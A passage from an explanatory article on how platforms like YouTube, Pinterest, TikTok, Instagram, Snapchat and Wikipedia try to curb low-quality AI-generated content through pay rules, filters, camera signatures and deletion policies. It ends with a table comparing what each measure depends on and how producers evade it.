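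The 2025 pay rule also probably had little to do with the removals. OutlierKit, a company that sells tools to YouTube creators, says a YouTube spokesperson attributed them to the rules on spam and deceptive practices. If so, they are evidence about closing channels rather than cutting their pay, and nobody outside YouTube knows how many other channels quietly lost theirs.

Slop didn't disappear. In late January, Tubefilter (2026) cited a Kapwing report that at least 18 slop channels were gone or had their videos hidden, but still found the genre prevalent. In March, *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, 2026) described a coordinated network of channels with synthetic news anchors and AI-written scripts about the war in Ukraine. One channel had claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed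 the port of Mykolaiv. It is unclear whether YouTube was paying for those views.

YouTube tightened the pay rule again in July 2026. According to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026), a report from Taiwan, a channel can lose its advertising income if it posts any of three kinds of video in bulk: repetitive and low-quality, emotionally manipulative, or showing AI characters discussing sensitive subjects. The war channels with synthetic anchors look like obvious targets, but a series about a cartoon monkey could still earn advertising income if each episode had a different story.

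Judging sameness instead of AI use also leads to mistakes. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports complaints from "faceless" creators, who never appear in their own videos. A hurried reviewer can mistake a channel whose creator researches local history and narrates it over old photographs for one that feeds encyclopaedia articles to a synthetic voice. YouTube has been testing surveys that ask viewers to help identify slop. Viewers can report whether a video wasted their time, which a detector can't measure, but they may also mark down videos they merely dislike.

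In December 2026 YouTube went further with music. *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the platform will stop paying for AI-generated songs because it wants to connect fans with "high-quality music made by humans". To enforce this rule, YouTube has to find out how each song was made. In May YouTube had assured creators that a label alone wouldn't affect their pay, but a musician who admits that AI generated a song now risks losing all the song's income from YouTube. That is a far stronger reason to hide the use of AI than a 7 percent drop in likes.

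Platforms can't cut off income they don't handle. A channel with enough viewers can still earn money from referral fees, supplement sales and coaching. The Burkinabe teenager partly wanted to scare people, so he might well have posted his coup video even without pay.

### Letting users filter AI content

Users can also do some of the filtering themselves. Since October 2025, Pinterest has let people ask for fewer AI pictures in categories such as beauty, art and fashion. That November, TikTok announced a slider that turns AI content up or down without removing it all. LinkedIn users can now flag a post with the option "Seems like AI slop", according to Gamble's *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles*.

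A filter can only remove posts that the platform recognises as AI-made. Suppose AI made 30 of every 100 posts in someone's feed and the platform recognises 60 percent of them. The filter removes 18 posts, and 12 of the remaining 82 are still AI-made, so the AI share falls from 30 percent to about 15 percent. If the platform recognises only a third, the share falls to about 22 percent.

A cartoonist who labels every video disappears from the feeds of people who have turned AI content down, while an undetected fake stays in. The more people use the filter, the more viewers a producer loses by labelling. Filter users may also trust the remaining posts too much, as people did in the experiments on implied authenticity, because they believe the platform has removed the fakes.

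This measure is still attractive for openly artificial slop, which no deepfake rule covers, and people who enjoy videos of talking fruit could keep watching them. Pinterest and TikTok could improve it by applying it to AI content they detect themselves as well as content that creators label, so that cartoonists who label their work don't lose viewers to those who don't.

### Proving that something is real

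Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, argued at the end of 2025 that it would become more practical to identify real media than fake. Camera makers could have their devices sign pictures as they take them. The camera computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody changes the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches, unless the editing program adds its own signed record.

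If cameras sign their photographs, slop producers don't need to disclose anything, because honest photographers supply proof of where their pictures came from. Viewers can't treat silence about a picture's origin as an admission that it is AI-generated, because anyone can write "Made it with my own hands!" under a picture. Signatures partly solve this problem, since faking one requires breaking into the camera or stealing its key.

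Pennycook and colleagues' experiments with "Verified" labels on headlines give some support for labelling reliable content as well as unreliable content. Nobody knows whether the labels would work as well on photographs in a fast-moving feed.

Instagram now puts a "camera capture" label on photos and videos that it can confirm came from a camera. According to KBY Technologies, the label currently covers only those taken with Instagram's own camera, and it doesn't affect a post's reach. Instagram stresses that a post without the label isn't necessarily AI.

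That caveat would become harder to maintain if the label spread. Plenty of honest people would be left without one:

- people with older or cheaper phones that can't sign pictures
- anyone posting scanned prints or old family photographs
- photographers whose editing software breaks the signature
- activists who fear that a signature could be traced to their device
- painters, animators and writers, who have no camera at the moment of creation.

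If viewers learned to expect proof, the people least able to supply it would look like liars. Viewers would trust a village photographer with a ten-year-old phone less than a newspaper with new cameras, even if both told the truth.

A signature also proves less than it seems to. Someone can point a signing camera at a screen that shows an AI picture, and the camera will correctly certify that it took a photograph. Similarly, a signed photo of a wooden statue doesn't show that the person who posted it carved the statue. Text has no equivalent of a signing camera, since people can retype a chatbot's answer word for word. The existing substitutes are weak. Substack's scanner, for example, rated a journalist's AI-assisted article "fully human".

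### Refusing careless work

Some publishers reject AI content whether or not it is labelled. In August 2025, for example, volunteers on the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators delete certain AI-written pages without the usual week of discussion. The rule applies when a page shows clear signs that nobody reviewed it, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user ("Here is your Wikipedia article") or references to books and papers that don't exist.

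This rule is close to Willison's definition of slop as unreviewed output, and it avoids the hard question of how much AI is too much. It also has an unusual advantage over a labelling rule, which a producer can evade by concealing the use of AI. To evade this rule reliably, the producer has to read the page, delete the stray sentences and replace the invented references with real ones, which is most of the work the rule is meant to bring about. A lazy producer could delete the telltale sentence and leave subtler errors, so editors still have to check the facts.

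In March 2026 the English Wikipedia went further and banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. Editors may still use AI to suggest basic corrections to their own prose and to help translate articles, if they check the result. The nurse who only wanted AI to fix spelling would be within this rule, but the gardener who used AI to turn notes into an article would break it, despite checking every line.

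The ban is harder to enforce than the deletion rule because it depends on whether a person or an AI wrote the text. An AI-written article that someone has checked may contain no proof of its origin, and an editor with a stiff, formulaic style may attract unfair suspicion. The ban may be most useful when somebody admits to using AI or leaves obvious traces, because other editors then don't have to debate whether that was acceptable.

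Wikipedia can do this because it has volunteers who care about the result, and because anyone can inspect a page's full history. Its contributors earn nothing per view, so mass producers have little to gain there. A video platform lacks the readers and the time to check every upload this way.

Snapchat therefore uses a cruder rule. According to Gamble, wholly AI-generated videos are ineligible for recommendation on Spotlight, Snapchat's feed of short videos, even if they are labelled. Like YouTube's rule on music, the rule gives producers a reason to hide their use of AI, and it depends entirely on Snapchat's ability to detect that use.

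The case for checking quality directly is strongest for children's videos. After 200 organisations wrote to YouTube about slop, the company told Fortune (2026) that it was developing AI labels for YouTube Kids, but gave no date. Many of the viewers can't read a label, and a toddler is unlikely to act on one. YouTube's pay rules are more useful because they count against children's videos that are confusing or make no sense. YouTube notes that mass production or automatic generation is often the cause. A channel that focuses heavily on low-quality children's content can lose all its pay. The rules apply equally to nonsensical cartoons drawn by hand.

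### What each measure depends on

The entries for Meta, YouTube and Snapchat describe their rules as announced, since nobody has yet published a test of how they affect slop.

| Measure | Does it need the producer's honesty? | What it depends on | How a producer gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reach for unlabelled realistic AI posts (Meta) | No, if detection works | Metadata, and willingness to punish repeat offenders | Strips the metadata or changes account |
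| Automatic labels (YouTube) | Partly, since creators can usually remove them | YouTube's own detector | Changes the disclosure status |
| Marks added by AI tools | No | Toolmakers who add marks and platforms that keep and read them | Uses a tool that adds none |
| No pay for mass-produced videos (YouTube) | No | Reviewers who can tell repetition from a consistent style | Varies the videos, or earns money elsewhere |
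| No pay for AI music (YouTube) | Partly | Declarations and detection | Passes the song off as human-made |
| Filters (Pinterest, TikTok) | Partly | Labels, detection and users who turn the filter on | Leaves the label off and avoids detection |
| Signed photographs | No, but honest people must supply proof | Camera makers, editing software and attentive viewers | Photographs a screen |
| Deletion of unreviewed pages (Wikipedia) | No | Volunteers who read the pages | Reviews the page, or hides the obvious signs |
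| Ban on AI-written articles (Wikipedia) | Partly | Admissions, visible traces and editors' judgment | Edits the text until it looks human |
| No recommendations for wholly AI-made videos (Snapchat) | No, if detection works | Snapchat's detection | Hides the signs of AI |
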